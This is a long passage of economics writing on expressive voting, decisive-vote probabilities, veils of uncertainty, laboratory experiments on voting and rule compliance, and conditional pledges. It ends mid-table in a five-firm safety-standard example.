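Suppose a million other people are voting on a $100 tax, and each is as likely to vote for it as against it. The chance that *n* such voters tie is about √(2/(π*n*)), or 0.0008 for a million. Voting for the tax therefore has an expected cost of about 8 cents for a voter who would lose $100 if it passed. With a thousand such voters, the chance of a tie is about 2.5 percent and the expected cost is about $2.50.

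These figures assume that voters are evenly divided. If each of the million independently had a 51 percent chance of voting for the tax, the chance of a tie would be about 1 in 10⁹⁰. Real voters can't know the odds so precisely. Someone who thinks every share of the vote from 45 to 55 percent is equally likely should put the chance of a tie at about 1 in 100,000, which makes her expected cost a tenth of a cent. *Experimental Evidence on Expressive Voting* (Tyran and Wagner, 2016) cites an estimate that a single vote had, on average, a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 American presidential election.

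The 8 cents is the expected cost of casting the vote. If the tax passes, she owes $100 like everybody else, though whether she pays it is a separate decision. A million people who each expect their own vote to cost 8 cents can together pass a tax that costs them $100 million.

### Not knowing whom a rule will burden

Buchanan and the economist Gordon Tullock gave another reason in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Constitutional rules last a long time, and people often can't tell what position they will occupy while the rules are in force. Economists call this a veil of uncertainty. It resembles the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, but the uncertainty is real, whereas Rawls asked people to imagine not knowing who they were.

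Suppose a ban on wood stoves would give every valley resident $200 worth of cleaner air and cost each of the 150 stove owners, who are 15 percent of residents, $800 for a new heater. An owner who has to replace her stove next month loses $600, so she opposes the ban. If the ban takes effect in twenty years, she may think she is no more likely than anyone else to have a stove by then. Her expected cost is then 15 percent of $800, or $120, which leaves her with an expected gain of $80. Every resident who is equally uncertain expects the same gain, so even selfish people could agree on the ban unanimously.

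Uncertainty of this kind lowers the expected cost even for someone whose vote is certain to decide the matter. But it works only on people who really are uncertain, and a farmer whose family has heated the same house with wood for a century has a good idea who will pay. For this reason, Buchanan later proposed delaying when new constitutional rules take effect. In *Expressive and Instrumental Voting*, Crampton and Farrant (2003) accept that a delay of two generations would separate all but the most far-sighted people from their interests, but ask why the people alive by then should find the rule any more acceptable than their predecessors would have if it had taken effect immediately.

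### From Tullock's charity to expressive voting

In "The Charity of the Uncharitable" (1971), Tullock compared giving $100 to charity with voting to tax everyone $100 for the same charity. Suppose a person would rather keep his money but likes to think of himself as charitable. Giving costs him $100. Voting for the tax costs him $100 only if his vote decides the result, so he can support the charity at little expected cost. A majority might pass the tax even though no voter would have given the money alone.

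Robert Goodin and Kevin Roberts made a similar argument in "The Ethical Voter" (1975). They supposed that people have both selfish and ethical preferences, and that something like civic duty brings them to the polls. Once there, a voter can do little for her own interests because her vote will hardly affect the result, so she is free to vote ethically. Goodin and Roberts inferred that political parties stand to gain more from a moral crusade than from arguing about who gets what.

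Wikisum's *Goodin and Roberts*, an anonymous student summary, includes a sharp objection to this. Ethical voters usually want something to happen, such as a change in abortion law. If one vote can do almost nothing for a voter's selfish aims, the same is true of her ethical aims.

The objection works only against people who vote solely for the sake of the result. In *Democracy and Decision* (1993), Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky supposed that voters also get something from the vote itself, and trade off their interest in the result against the satisfaction of expressing support. Brennan and Buchanan had earlier compared voting to cheering at a match, which spectators do out of loyalty and without expecting to change the score. Hamlin and Jennings (2011), in *Expressive Political Behaviour*, define an expressive benefit more narrowly as one that comes from the meaning of an act. The pleasure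 of eating a favourite fruit doesn't count, because it comes from the act but not from its meaning. Someone who writes to the local newspaper to complain about the bus service, knowing that nothing will change, may get an expressive benefit from having taken a stand.

### Which motives gain when a vote hardly counts

Let *p* be a voter's decisiveness, *V* the dollar value she places on the good the rule would do for others, and *C* what it would cost her after her own share of the benefit. Let *e* be the expressive payoff she gets from voting for the rule instead of against it. Her choice changes the result only with probability *p*, and in that case she gains *V* and loses *C*. She gets *e* whatever happens. She therefore votes for the rule if

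*p*(*V* − *C*) + *e* > 0

If a voter gets no expressive payoff, *e* is zero and only the sign of *V* − *C* matters. A voter who would not impose the tax if the decision were hers alone will also vote against it in an electorate of a million, however small her expected cost. The table shows three voters who would each lose $100 from a tax.

| Voter | *V* | *e* | Her vote is certain to decide | *p* = 0.01 | *p* = 0.0008 |
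|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares a lot about the result | $150 | $0 | +$50 | +$0.50 | +$0.04 |
| Cares a little about the result | $60 | $0 | −$40 | −$0.40 | −$0.03 |
| Likes to express support | $0 | $2 | −$98 | +$1.00 | +$1.92 |

Only the expressive voter changes sides. She opposes the tax when her vote is certain to decide the outcome, and supports it once *p* falls below *e*/(*C* − *V*), which for her is 2 percent. The voter who cares a little about the result would give up $60 to see the cause succeed. That voter has more sympathy for the cause than the expressive voter does, but votes no in every column.

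Generality can lead a voter who cares only about results to support the contribution, because it raises *V* without raising *C*. Suppose the resident who works outside the valley values a neighbour's dollar a twentieth as much as her own. A lone gift of $100 is worth about $25 to her, while the compulsory contribution is worth nearly $20,000. She votes for the contribution whether there are three voters or a million. Brennan and Buchanan's argument about general rules therefore works even for people who care only about results, whereas Tullock's works only for people who enjoy taking a side.

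Expressive motives need not win in a large electorate, though writers on expressive voting often conclude that they must. Expressive motives do outweigh private benefits there, because a person's own $100 doesn't grow with the population, but her concern for others may grow with it. If a rule would bring a million people $400 each, the same resident values it at $20 million. Even a 1 in 100,000 chance of deciding the result makes her vote worth $200 to her, far more than the $2 of satisfaction in the table. Few people may reason like this in a polling booth, but those who do have as much reason to think about consequences in a national referendum as at a village meeting.

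A sense of duty can make a vote for a public good cheap or keep it from being cheap, depending on the form it takes. If a resident believes that decent people vote for clean air, her satisfaction in doing so is an expressive payoff, and it has more influence on her choice because her vote is unlikely to decide the outcome. But the moralist in Alger and Laslier's model imagines other people voting as she does. If she imagines a fifth of an electorate of one million copying her, that is enough votes to swing any close contest, so she weighs the full cost of the tax against its full benefit. Her vote isn't cheap in Tullock's sense, even though she knows that her own ballot will probably change nothing.

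Brennan and the economist Alan Hamlin credit the German philosopher Hartmut Kliemt with the phrase "veil of insignificance" for the position of a voter in a large electorate. She may know exactly what a tax would cost her, but her vote is too insignificant for that to matter much. In 1992 the economist Gebhard Kirchgässner widened the subject to what he called low-cost decisions, in which the person deciding bears little of the consequences. These include a judge's rulings as well as a citizen's vote. In the inequality, a judge has a *C* near zero because other people live with her ruling, and a *p* of one because the ruling, unlike a vote, is certain to have an effect. Her concern for the result therefore counts in full.

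### Experiments on decisiveness

Testing whether low decisiveness makes people vote more morally requires varying decisiveness while holding everything else constant. Tullock's comparison doesn't do this, since replacing a gift with a tax also makes other people pay and raises more for the charity. John Carter and Stephen Guerette avoided this problem in the first experiment, in 1992. Each participant decided alone whether to donate part of $2, knowing that the decision had either a high or a low probability of taking effect. According to Tyran and Wagner, the results gave the theory no clear support.

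In 1996 Alastair Fischer asked 82 students to make choices under several voting rules. He would draw one student at random and either give that student 200 Australian dollars or send the money to charity. Under one rule, the student's own earlier choice determined where the money went. Under another, a majority of the class decided, and Fischer estimated that one vote had about a 1 percent chance of changing the outcome. Under a third, only other people's votes counted. Across all 82 students, choices did not differ significantly when a vote had no chance of counting. The difference was significant among the 20 who changed their choice between rules, but a test on those 20 leaves out everyone whose choice did not depend on whether their vote was decisive.

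Tyran (2002), in *Voting when Money and Morals Conflict*, came closer to a real referendum. Each participant received about $10 and voted on whether the group should donate its money. In one version, everybody donated if the proposal passed. In another, only those who had voted for it did, which made voting for a winning proposal expensive. Tyran also asked the 220 participants how they expected others to vote. If people vote more morally when their vote is unlikely to be decisive, those who expected a lopsided result should have been the most willing to vote for the donation, but they were not. Support rose with the support people expected from others, and Tyran concluded that expectations seem to change the benefits of expressive voting and not its costs.

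That conclusion suggests another way for a shared norm to encourage support. If a resident enjoys voting for clean air more when she expects her neighbours to vote for it too, sharing the norm raises her *e* without changing *p* or *C*. However, the evidence for this is only a correlation, and people who favour a donation may assume that others do too.

In 2009, Timothy Feddersen, Sean Gailmard and Alvaro Sandroni reported the best-known evidence on the other side. They put 104 participants in groups of 4 to 24. Some members of each group had no vote and earned more under a fair option, which also gave the group more money in total. The others could vote, for a small fee, and earned more under a selfish option. The experimenters drew one vote at random to decide for the whole group, so each voter's chance of deciding ranged from 9 to 100 percent, depending on how many people had a vote. Among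 those who voted, the share choosing the fair option rose as that chance fell, though it stayed below half.

People who wanted the fair option purely for the others' sake would have preferred it whatever their chance of deciding the outcome, so the pattern suggests expressive motives. But selfish participants with little chance of deciding the outcome can save the fee by abstaining, which makes the remaining voters more ethical on average even if nobody has changed her mind. Consistent with this, the number of selfish votes changed more sharply than the number of ethical ones as the chance of deciding the outcome varied.

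Moses Shayo and Alon Harel tested a much wider range of probabilities in 2012. Their 360 participants voted in groups of six on how to divide $50. Four members of each group would share the money, and the other two could vote but had no stake in the result. When members with a stake had a 24 percent chance of deciding the outcome, 29 percent of them chose an equal division. When the chance was 0.01 percent, 40 percent did, but the difference is only weakly significant. Among those with no stake, between 75 and 100 percent chose equality at every probability. Having no stake was thus associated with a much larger difference than having almost no influence. This gives more support to general rules and veils of uncertainty, which can reduce what a voter stands to lose, than to the theory that people vote morally because their votes are unlikely to decide the outcome.

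In a 2014 study, Emir Kamenica and Louisa Egan Brad gave 459 people $5, $10 or $15 each and let groups of nine choose whether to equalise the money. About half the choices favoured equality, and the proportion didn't depend on how likely a vote was to decide the outcome. Of the nine experiments that Tyran and Wagner compare, two clearly support the low-cost theory, three support it weakly and four don't support it. One of the two that clearly support it is Ivo Bischoff and Henrik Egbert's study of 418 participants. People in that study voted for donations more often when they thought their votes were less likely to be decisive, but also when they thought the charity was important and when it was popular with others.

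Letting one randomly drawn vote decide the result gives experimenters precise control, but it makes that voter solely responsible. In an ordinary election, people can tell themselves that everybody caused the outcome, and they seldom think about probabilities. Morton and Tyran (2012), in *Ethical versus Selfish Motivations and Turnout in Small and Large Electorates*, therefore used ordinary majority voting, in electorates of 6 to 600 people recruited from outside universities. Some participants would earn 19 Danish kroner if the first party won and 15 if the second won, but a win for the second party would raise other participants' earnings from 5 kroner to 15 or 19. Between 9 and 15 percent of those who stood to lose money if the second party won voted for it anyway. To allow for mistakes, Morton and Tyran compared this with an election in which the second party had no ethical advantage,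 where about 3 percent chose it in one experiment.

Ethical voting did not increase with the size of the electorate. When two-thirds of the voters had an interest in one party, Morton and Tyran calculated that a majority voter's chance of deciding the election fell from about 42 percent in an electorate of 6 to about one in a trillion in an electorate of 300. But only 4 kroner, or 80 cents, was at stake, so an ethical vote was cheap even in the smallest group, and a larger electorate could make it only slightly cheaper. Ethical votes were somewhat more common when the better party would raise total earnings more, as they would be if participants cared about results, even though the people voting for it would then earn less than those they helped.

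In *Expressive voting and political ideology in a laboratory democracy*, Wiese and Jong-A-Pin (2017) also varied the size of the electorate and reported mixed results.

Outside the laboratory, Sobel and Wagner (2004), in *Expressive Voting and Government Redistribution*, found support for Tullock's prediction that governments spend more on welfare payments where a single voter is less likely to decide the result. Places with large electorates differ from those with small ones in many other ways, so this comparison is less direct than the experiments. French presidential elections offer clearer evidence that some people vote for expressive reasons. Voters in some overseas territories used to vote after mainland exit polls had revealed the winner. By one estimate, this information reduced their turnout by about 11 percent. Many people still voted, and they can hardly have been trying to change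 the result.

### Voting for the common good in California

Laboratory votes concern a few dollars and an outcome the experimenters labelled ethical. In *The Common Good and Voter Polarization*, Kendall and Matsusaka (2025) looked for moral voting in surveys about 168 California ballot propositions from 1986 to 2020, including ones on taxes, capital punishment and marijuana. In their model, a voter considers how far a proposal is from her own ideological position and how much it would do for the common good, a benefit she may value more or less than others do. For example, a tax for flood defences might be higher than she likes but protect the whole community.

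A proposition may win by a landslide because voters think it is good for everyone or because the alternative is extreme. Kendall and Matsusaka separate these explanations by observing when voters with different ideologies move in the same direction, and by assuming that moderate proposals are more common than extreme ones. They estimate that 74 percent of voters gave the common good substantial weight. Removing this concern for the common good would have changed the average voter's probability of supporting a proposition as much as moving her ideology 63 percent of the way from the median Democrat's to the median Republican's.

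This is encouraging for Brennan and Buchanan, whose argument needed many people to share a conception of the public good and to act on it when voting for rules. But Kendall and Matsusaka assume some of that sharing in their model. In it, fully informed voters would all agree on which option served the common good, and they disagree only because they have different information. Kendall and Matsusaka also assume that voters get satisfaction from the vote itself, because nobody expects to cast the deciding vote in California. Their estimates therefore can't show whether having little chance of deciding the outcome made anyone more public-spirited. The same people might have given the common good as much weight if their votes had been certain to decide the outcome.

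### Cheap votes for bad rules

A voter who gives up little by expressing generosity gives up just as little by expressing spite or prejudice. Tyran and Wagner mention the British referendum of 2016, after which many people who had voted to leave the European Union out of patriotism or in protest said they would have voted to remain if they had thought leaving was a real possibility. The problem may be worse for constitutions than for ordinary laws. Brennan and Hamlin warned in 2002 that voters who are uncertain about their own future positions have even less reason to think about consequences, which gives expressive motives more influence. Constitutions also deal with rights, justice and nationhood, on which people enjoy taking a stand. Crampton and Farrant observe that even a technical dispute over car insurance in California could become a vote for "the little guy" or against the trial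 lawyers.

Brennan and Hamlin's remedy was to have a small convention, chosen by lot to resemble the population, draft the constitution and then let the public ratify it. Each member's vote would matter enough to make her think about results, and the questions would be general enough to draw her away from narrow interests. Crampton and Farrant reply that the members would acquire a new shared interest in doing well under the constitution they write, and might, for instance, appoint themselves as its supreme court. If the public can reject the draft, the members have to please voters, whose expressive preferences then again shape the draft.

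Crampton and Farrant illustrate the dilemma with Ulysses's ship. The sailors love to boast that they will hear the Sirens, who would probably devour them. Since no sailor expects his own vote to decide the course, each votes for the Sirens, and the ship sails to them. If the crew hands the decision to a small committee and lets itself be tied up, the committee sells everyone else into slavery. If the crew stays free to overrule the committee, it votes for the Sirens again.

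The story depends on the sailors expecting a large majority one way or the other. If a thousand sailors were evenly divided, each would have about a 2.5 percent chance of deciding the course, which is too high a risk of death for the pleasure of a boast. If they expect the crew to choose the Sirens, one more vote for the Sirens does no harm by itself, and the expectation fulfils itself. This danger is greatest when everybody likes the same bad idea and knows that everybody else does. If they expect the crew to choose Greece, the boast is just as safe, but enough boasts will make the vote close, and then prudent sailors have a reason to stop.

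Ordinary politics can limit the damage. Crampton and Farrant point out that voters punish governments when the economy does badly, so a politician who won office on popular but harmful promises has a reason to break some of them. A binding constitution would remove that flexibility. They end with Buchanan's answer, that lasting reform needs a change in ethical attitudes, and call this a hard problem in the same class as turning public officials into angels. If they are right that expressive motives dominate constitutional votes, both having a shared ethical conception and what it contains matter more. Voters whose shared ideal is toughness, for example, can enact a bad criminal code with as little personal sacrifice as a good one would require.

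### The cost of knowing what to vote for

Even a well-meaning voter has to find out which rule would do good, and this takes no less effort when her vote is unlikely to decide the result. Anthony Downs argued in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) that voters have little reason to inform themselves, a condition now known as rational ignorance. In another 1971 article, quoted by the blog Cafe Hayek (2017), Tullock compared the voter with someone buying a car. The buyer makes the effort to find out which car is best because he alone bears the consequences of a mistake. A voter who studies the issues has to do all the work herself, but her vote has very little effect on the result.

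Suppose two rules for cleaning the valley's air are on the ballot, and the better one is worth $400 more to each resident. A resident who knows nothing about them might as well toss a coin. She could learn which rule is better by reading for two evenings. If the other residents are evenly divided, she has a 2.5 percent chance of deciding the result, so a vote for the better rule is worth $10 more to her than a vote for the other. Reading raises her chance of voting for the better rule from 50 to 100 percent, so it is worth $5 to her. With a million voters, the reading would be worth 16 cents.

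How much she gains from reading depends on her motives. If she counts a neighbour's dollar as worth a twentieth of her own, the same reading is worth about $250 to her, because a better rule would help 999 other people. An expressive motive gives her much less reason to read, because she enjoys voting for clean air whether or not the rule would clean it, and finding out that the fund wastes its money might spoil her enjoyment. Bryan Caplan has similarly argued that people choose political beliefs partly for comfort. Someone who believes that arsenic cures headaches will soon suffer for it, while someone who wrongly believes that tariffs make the country richer loses almost nothing from their own mistake. Because one vote is unlikely to decide the outcome, a voter gives up little by expressing a moral view and also loses little by being wrong.

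The evidence from California partly fits this. About 12 percent of the answers in Kendall and Matsusaka's surveys were undecided, and more than half of those came from people who hadn't heard of the proposition, although most of the surveys took place only a week or two before the election. But they estimate that a voter's information about the common good was right about 65 percent of the time, compared with a third for guessing in their model.

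Large numbers of poorly informed voters can also choose better together than any of them would alone. If each of a thousand voters independently has a 55 percent chance of recognising the better rule, the majority will choose it more than 99 percent of the time. This is Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785. It fails if voters make the same mistake, as they may when they all rely on one newspaper or share a flattering belief. People who share an ethical conception may be especially prone to such shared mistakes if they also trust the same authorities on how to put it into practice.

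The outcome of a majority vote can also be no better than the best proposal on the ballot, and somebody has to do the work of writing the proposals. A politician may do it to win votes from people who like to support good causes. But if those voters haven't read the proposals, they may elect the candidate whose rule sounds more public-spirited instead of the one whose rule would clean more air.

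## Supporting a rule and keeping it

A valley resident may sincerely want the compulsory $100 contribution, vote for it, and still try to avoid paying once it passes. Viktor Vanberg and Buchanan explained why in "Rational Choice and Moral Order" (1988) by distinguishing a person's constitutional interest in having a rule in force for everyone from her compliance interest in keeping that rule herself.

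If all thousand residents pay, each ends up $400 better off than if nobody does. If only one woman keeps her $100 and nobody punishes her, she gains a further $99.50. She therefore has a strong constitutional interest in the rule but no compliance interest. Vanberg quotes a similar remark by Buchanan's teacher Frank Knight, that all the players of a game have an interest in its rules being generally obeyed, but each is tempted to cheat because he wants to win.

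This is a difficulty for the view that shared norms work best in the choice of rules. A resident whose conviction would lead her to give up at most $60 will accept the $4.60 cost of joining the campaign, but she won't give up $99.50 to keep the rule when no inspector is looking. A norm can therefore be strong enough to get a good rule adopted but too weak to make the people who adopted it comply. Kliemt made a related objection to *The Reason of Rules*, that showing why people have reason to want rules doesn't explain what sustains the rules afterwards.

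### Which rules sustain themselves

With some rules, the interest in having the rule and the interest in keeping it coincide. If a telephone call drops and both people ring back at once, both get an engaged tone. Once everyone expects the original caller to ring back, neither person gains by doing anything else. Lewisch (1995), in *Punishment, Public Law Enforcement, and the Protective State*, adds that nobody gains by breaking a rule of grammar or introducing a private currency. But people do gain by passing fake money or using false weights, because others trust the standard. A shopkeeper may want to use the same kilogram as everyone else but also want his own scales to read high.

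Vanberg and Buchanan classified the rules that people can gain by breaking according to whom a violation harms. Someone who breaks a trust rule, such as keeping promises, telling the truth or respecting property, harms particular people, who can then refuse to deal with her. Solidarity rules include not littering and paying one's fair share. Breaking one spreads a small harm over the whole group, so no victim can withdraw cooperation from the offender without withdrawing it from everybody else.

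A firewood merchant who delivers short loads will lose the customers he cheats, and others too if those customers talk. That gives him a reason to be honest even in a city of a million people, though a weaker one if he sells mainly to tourists. Vanberg and Buchanan therefore thought that trust rules could sustain themselves in large groups, while solidarity rules would need either a small group or organised enforcement. The rule that everyone contributes to clean air is a solidarity rule, since a neighbour who refuses to pay still breathes the air.

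### Taxes and promises

Vanberg describes politics as an exchange of commitments, in which people promise either to pay their shares of a common good or to submit to rules that bind them all. When people share a constitutional interest in a rule but have too little compliance interest to sustain it, they can sensibly agree to a means of enforcing it too. Vanberg doubts that citizens would pay their taxes without enforcement.

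American tax data support him. The Internal Revenue Service estimated that in 2014–2016 taxpayers failed to report about 1 percent of their wages, on which employers withhold tax, but about 55 percent of income that others rarely or never report to the government. The same population, with the same beliefs about honesty and public services, reports much less of its income when it has an opportunity to evade. People who earn income that others don't report may be less scrupulous to begin with, but that could hardly explain the whole gap.

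A wage earner who votes for a tax seldom has to find out how strong her interest in complying is, because her employer deducts the money. Supporting the tax and paying it become nearly the same decision. In *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, a chapter of *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), Buchanan observed that almost anyone will comply "voluntarily" if punishment is certain and severe enough, and that compliance for any other reason is hard to observe. High tax receipts are therefore weak evidence that taxpayers share a norm of paying.

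Someone who signs a voluntary pledge has no such help. If the residents only promise one another to give $100 a year, each of them gains every year by breaking the promise. A resident's neighbours may applaud when she signs at a public meeting, but she makes the payment in private.

### Constitutions as conventions

In "Why a Constitution?" (1989), Russell Hardin argued that a constitution lasts because it coordinates people. Once most of them expect the others to follow it, anyone who tries to depart from it will mostly harm herself. He rejected the idea that a constitution is an exchange of promises, because a contract needs an outside enforcer to stop the parties from cheating and a constitution has none. Peter Ordeshook defended a similar view in "Constitutional Stability" (1992).

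Suppose a president loses an election and orders the army to keep him in office. Each officer is safest obeying whomever he expects the other officers to obey. He risks prison if he backs the president while they obey the winner, but obeying the constitution is dangerous if they back the president. A constitution that everybody knows lets the officers form the same expectation before the crisis begins, so each can follow it out of prudence alone.

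The officer's private cost of keeping the rule depends on what the others do, and it disappears once he is confident that they will keep it too. A shared conception of who rightfully holds office can therefore lower that cost by making him more confident. A resident's conviction that she ought to give to the fund doesn't lower her cost of giving in this way. A shared belief that everybody will follow the constitution would lower the officer's cost just as well, even if the officers didn't admire it.

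*Coordination and Coercion* makes the broader claim that people keep most rules because coordinating with other credible rule-followers is valuable in itself. This is plausible for rules about who holds office, when a term ends or which court has the last word. People need a single answer to such questions, and everyone notices when someone defies it. The political scientist Georg Vanberg (2011) argues in *Substance vs. procedure* that anyone choosing a constitution should consider how it will be enforced, and that this favours rules about procedure. One likely reason is that citizens can easily see whether a parliament held the required vote but can argue indefinitely about whether a tax is excessive.

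The coordination view fails for the clean-air contribution because a resident still gains by withholding it when everyone else pays. People likewise gain by secretly evading taxes or exceeding a fishing quota when everyone else complies. The view can also fail for the people with the most power. Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, asks why a popular president would respect constitutional limits that block what he and most of the country want. Only the country's own members can enforce those limits, and they may prefer to let the president exceed them.

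In Barry Weingast's "The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law" (1997), a ruler can seize property from one group of citizens as long as the others don't resist, and he can pay them not to with part of what he takes. A clear constitution helps citizens recognise the seizure as a violation, but the bystanders would still lose their payment by resisting. They need a reason to accept that loss, such as expecting to be the next victims or believing that the seizure is wrong.

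Hardin answered the contribution example well by pointing out that people don't have to coordinate on paying taxes if they can coordinate on a government that collects them. In the valley, the treasurer, the inspectors and the constable might each do their jobs because they expect the others to do theirs, and a penalty above $99.50 would then give reluctant residents a reason to contribute. This explains how a rule that nobody wants to keep can be enforced through other rules that people do want to keep. It doesn't help a group that has no government to coordinate on, or whose members are unwilling to create one.

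### Rules that groups choose for themselves

People may keep a rule more readily when they have voted for it. Jean-Robert Tyran and Lars Feld tested this in "Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non-deterrent" (2006). Participants in groups of three had 20 points each, and every point contributed to a common pot returned half a point to each member. A participant could gain 10 points by keeping all 20 instead of contributing them. A severe law imposed a 14-point fine on anyone who contributed fewer than 20, which was more than they could gain by keeping points. A mild law imposed a fine of only 4 points, so a selfish participant would still break it.

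The mild law did little to raise contributions when the experimenters imposed it. Groups that adopted the same law by vote contributed much more. Tyran and Feld found that voting for the law led people to expect more cooperation from others, and that people tended to obey when they expected many others to obey.

The groups that voted for the law may simply have had more cooperative members. Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman addressed this problem in "Institutions and Behavior" (2010). Participants in groups of four played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in pairs, then voted on whether to fine anyone who took advantage of a cooperating partner. The fine was large enough to make cooperation the better response to a partner who cooperated. A computer then decided at random whether to follow the group's vote or make the choice itself, and participants knew which had happened.

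Right after the vote, 72 percent of participants cooperated in groups that had chosen the fine, compared with 50 percent in groups where the computer had imposed it. A gap remained among people who had personally voted for the fine, so the difference can't be entirely due to some groups having more cooperative people. Participants may have learned something about their partners from the vote. They may also have felt that the rule was more their own.

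In a group of four, a vote has a good chance of deciding the result, so a vote for the fine is fairly good evidence that the voter wants cooperation. It is weaker evidence in an electorate of a million, where a single vote is so unlikely to decide the result that people can support a public good at very little expected cost. A resident who learns that 80 percent of a large electorate voted for the contribution knows that it is popular, but much less about how many people will pay it. The laboratory results may therefore exaggerate how much a referendum increases compliance.

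In "Institution Formation in Public Goods Games" (2009), Michael Kosfeld, Akira Okada and Arno Riedl let each person in a group of four choose whether to join an organisation that would punish any of its members who failed to contribute everything. It was set up only if everyone who joined agreed. Those who didn't join could still keep their money. In one version, each token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to everyone, as in the 2001 experiment on conditional cooperation, so three contributors would gain even if the fourth person gave nothing.

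Groups that set up an organisation contributed more and earned more. Yet participants often refused to set one up if an outsider would free ride on it, even though they would have earned more by going ahead, and most of the organisations that formed included all four members. Participants had a constitutional interest in binding themselves, but many acted against it rather than let someone else avoid the obligation to contribute.

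Voting can also be expensive. Salahshour, Shabani and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Participation Costs Narrow Democratic Cooperation*, using computer simulations and an experiment on 76 groups of five people recruited through the online platform Prolific. In each of 25 rounds, each participant received 10 units and chose how much to put in a pot, which the experimenters doubled. In control groups, everyone got an equal share. In the other groups, members could vote to divide the pot equally, or to give it only to those who had contributed at least the average or only to those who had contributed no more than the average. They could also abstain. Voting cost 0, 1 or 3 units.

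| Arrangement | Average contribution | Members who abstained | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, no vote | 3.88 | – | 13.88 |
| Free vote | 6.99 | 2.4% | 16.99 |
| Vote costs 1 unit | 6.44 | 26.7% | 15.72 |
| Vote costs 3 units | 5.12 | 40.0% | 13.35 |

Earnings are what participants kept plus what they got back, minus the cost of voting. Groups that paid 3 units to vote contributed more than the control groups but earned slightly less on average, because the cost of voting offset the gain. This difference in earnings is small enough to be due to chance.

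Salahshour and colleagues call the problem democratic free riding. A member who abstains still benefits when others vote to reward contributors, because the reward encourages everyone to contribute. When voting cost 3 units, abstainers got back 1.84 units more per round than voters in the same group, after the cost of voting. The team's simulations had suggested that a small charge for voting might improve the result by mainly driving away people who voted to reward low contributors. With real participants, the charge mainly led more people to abstain.

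This experiment doesn't show that voting for a rule makes people keep it better. The control groups had no rule rewarding contributors, so the reward alone could explain the higher contributions. A charge of 3 units is also 30 percent of a participant's income for the round, which is far more than most people give up to cast a ballot and closer to the burden of attending every meeting of the clean-air committee.

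### Pledges that bind only if enough people join

A group that can't tax its members can ask them for pledges. The first people to sign an ordinary pledge risk paying when few others do. A conditional pledge, which economists call an assurance contract, removes that risk because it takes effect only when a set number of people have signed. The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact is one example. Each member state promises to give its presidential electors to the candidate who wins the most votes nationwide, but only once the members together control at least 270 of the 538 electors.

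The legal scholar Dan Kahan argues in *The Logic of Reciprocity* that people who trust others to give their fair share will give too, and that lawmakers should therefore try to promote trust. A conditional pledge lets people commit with less trust. The resident who would feel guilty about breaking Sugden's principle of reciprocity had to be about 66 percent sure of her neighbours before giving. If the pledge binds only when 201 people have signed, she can sign however pessimistic she is. She pays nothing if too few sign, and if enough do, she pays $100 and avoids guilt that would have been worse than paying. Her private cost is still $99.50 when plenty of others have signed, but she no longer risks bearing it alone.

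A selfish resident has less reason to sign, because she gains only if hers is the last signature the pledge needs, and that is very unlikely in a large group.

Requiring all thousand signatures would solve this, because nobody could refuse without stopping the project. But it would also give everyone a veto. If each resident independently had a 99 percent chance of signing, the chance of all thousand signing would be about 1 in 23,000. A resident who realized that the project depended on her signature might also demand payment for it.

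At the other extreme, the threshold should be at least 201, since with fewer contributors the signers would lose money or at best break even. A threshold of 201 may still put people off, because the participants who refused to set up an organisation with one outsider would dislike seeing 799 neighbours pay nothing.

The best threshold depends on how many people each resident requires to pay before she will. Suppose 250 will pay if at least 250 people do, another 400 will pay only if at least 600 do, and the remaining 350 will never pay. With a threshold of 250, only the first 250 sign, and each gains $25. With a threshold of 600, all 650 willing residents sign, and each gains $225. With a threshold of 700, the pledge fails. An organiser who doesn't know these numbers could ask each resident to write down her condition, then collect from the largest group whose members' conditions are all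 met, which would be the same 650.

People who expect a pledge to fail may not bother to sign it. Alex Tabarrok suggested in 1998 that the organiser should pay every signer a small sum if the threshold isn't reached, which gives even a pessimist a reason to sign. The organiser takes on a risk, because if he offers $5 per signer and gets 899 signers when the threshold is 900, he owes $4,495.

Even a well-chosen threshold does not ensure that signers will pay. When the 650 residents have signed, each of them can still save $99.50 by not paying. If a fifth of signers default, a pledge that takes effect with 201 signatures brings in only about 161 payments, and everyone who pays loses about $19.50. The threshold would have to be above 250 to protect those who pay, and setting it correctly requires a good estimate of how many signers will default.

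The Free State Project ran into this problem. It asked people who wanted smaller government to promise to move to New Hampshire within five years of the 20,000th signature. It reached that number in 2016, but by 2022 only about 6,000 participants had moved. Moving house costs far more than signing, and the organisers could not make anyone move.

When people pledge money, the solution is to collect it before the result is known. If each signer gives $100 to a bank, which returns it if too few others join, nobody can sign without paying. Crowdfunding websites similarly take card details in advance and charge the cards only if a project reaches its target. The residents then have to watch only the person who spends the money.

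A promise to change behavior is harder to secure in advance than a payment. A household can't prove now that it won't burn wood next winter, so someone has to check its chimney then. Signers could leave a deposit that they forfeit if an inspector catches them, but it must exceed what they would save by cheating, and by more if cheating is likely to go unnoticed. They would also have to pay the inspector, and the pledge can include that expense. If inspection costs $20 per signer, the 650 residents would still gain $205 each.

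Reliable information about who has complied isn't always enough to make countries keep a rule they supported. The Kyoto Protocol, under which industrial countries promised to limit greenhouse gas emissions, was a conditional pledge. It would take effect only once at least 55 countries had ratified it, including industrial countries that had produced at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. It came into force in 2005. Canada's own published figures showed that its emissions were far above its target, and in 2011 it announced that it would withdraw.

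## When a firm is like a voter and when it is not

A firm can support a safety standard by adopting it alone or by backing a rule that makes every firm in its industry adopt it. Adopting it alone is like giving $100 to the clean-air fund, and backing the rule is like voting for the compulsory contribution. But unlike a valley resident who pays for cleaner air, a firm that spends more on safety may lose customers to rivals that spend less.

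### Five firms and a safety standard

Suppose five equal-sized firms make the same hazardous product, and an accident at any one of them would drive customers away from all five. Adopting a safety standard costs a firm $10 million and makes accidents less likely, which is worth $4 million to each of the five. A lone adopter therefore loses $6 million. If it also has to raise its prices and loses $5 million in sales to its rivals, its total loss is $11 million. If all five adopt the standard, each pays $10 million, gains $20 million from the five adoptions, and loses no sales to the others, so each comes out $10 million ahead.

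The table assumes that an adopter loses $1.25 million in sales to each rival that hasn't adopted.

| Rivals that adopt | Its result if it adopts | Its result if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$11 million | $0 |
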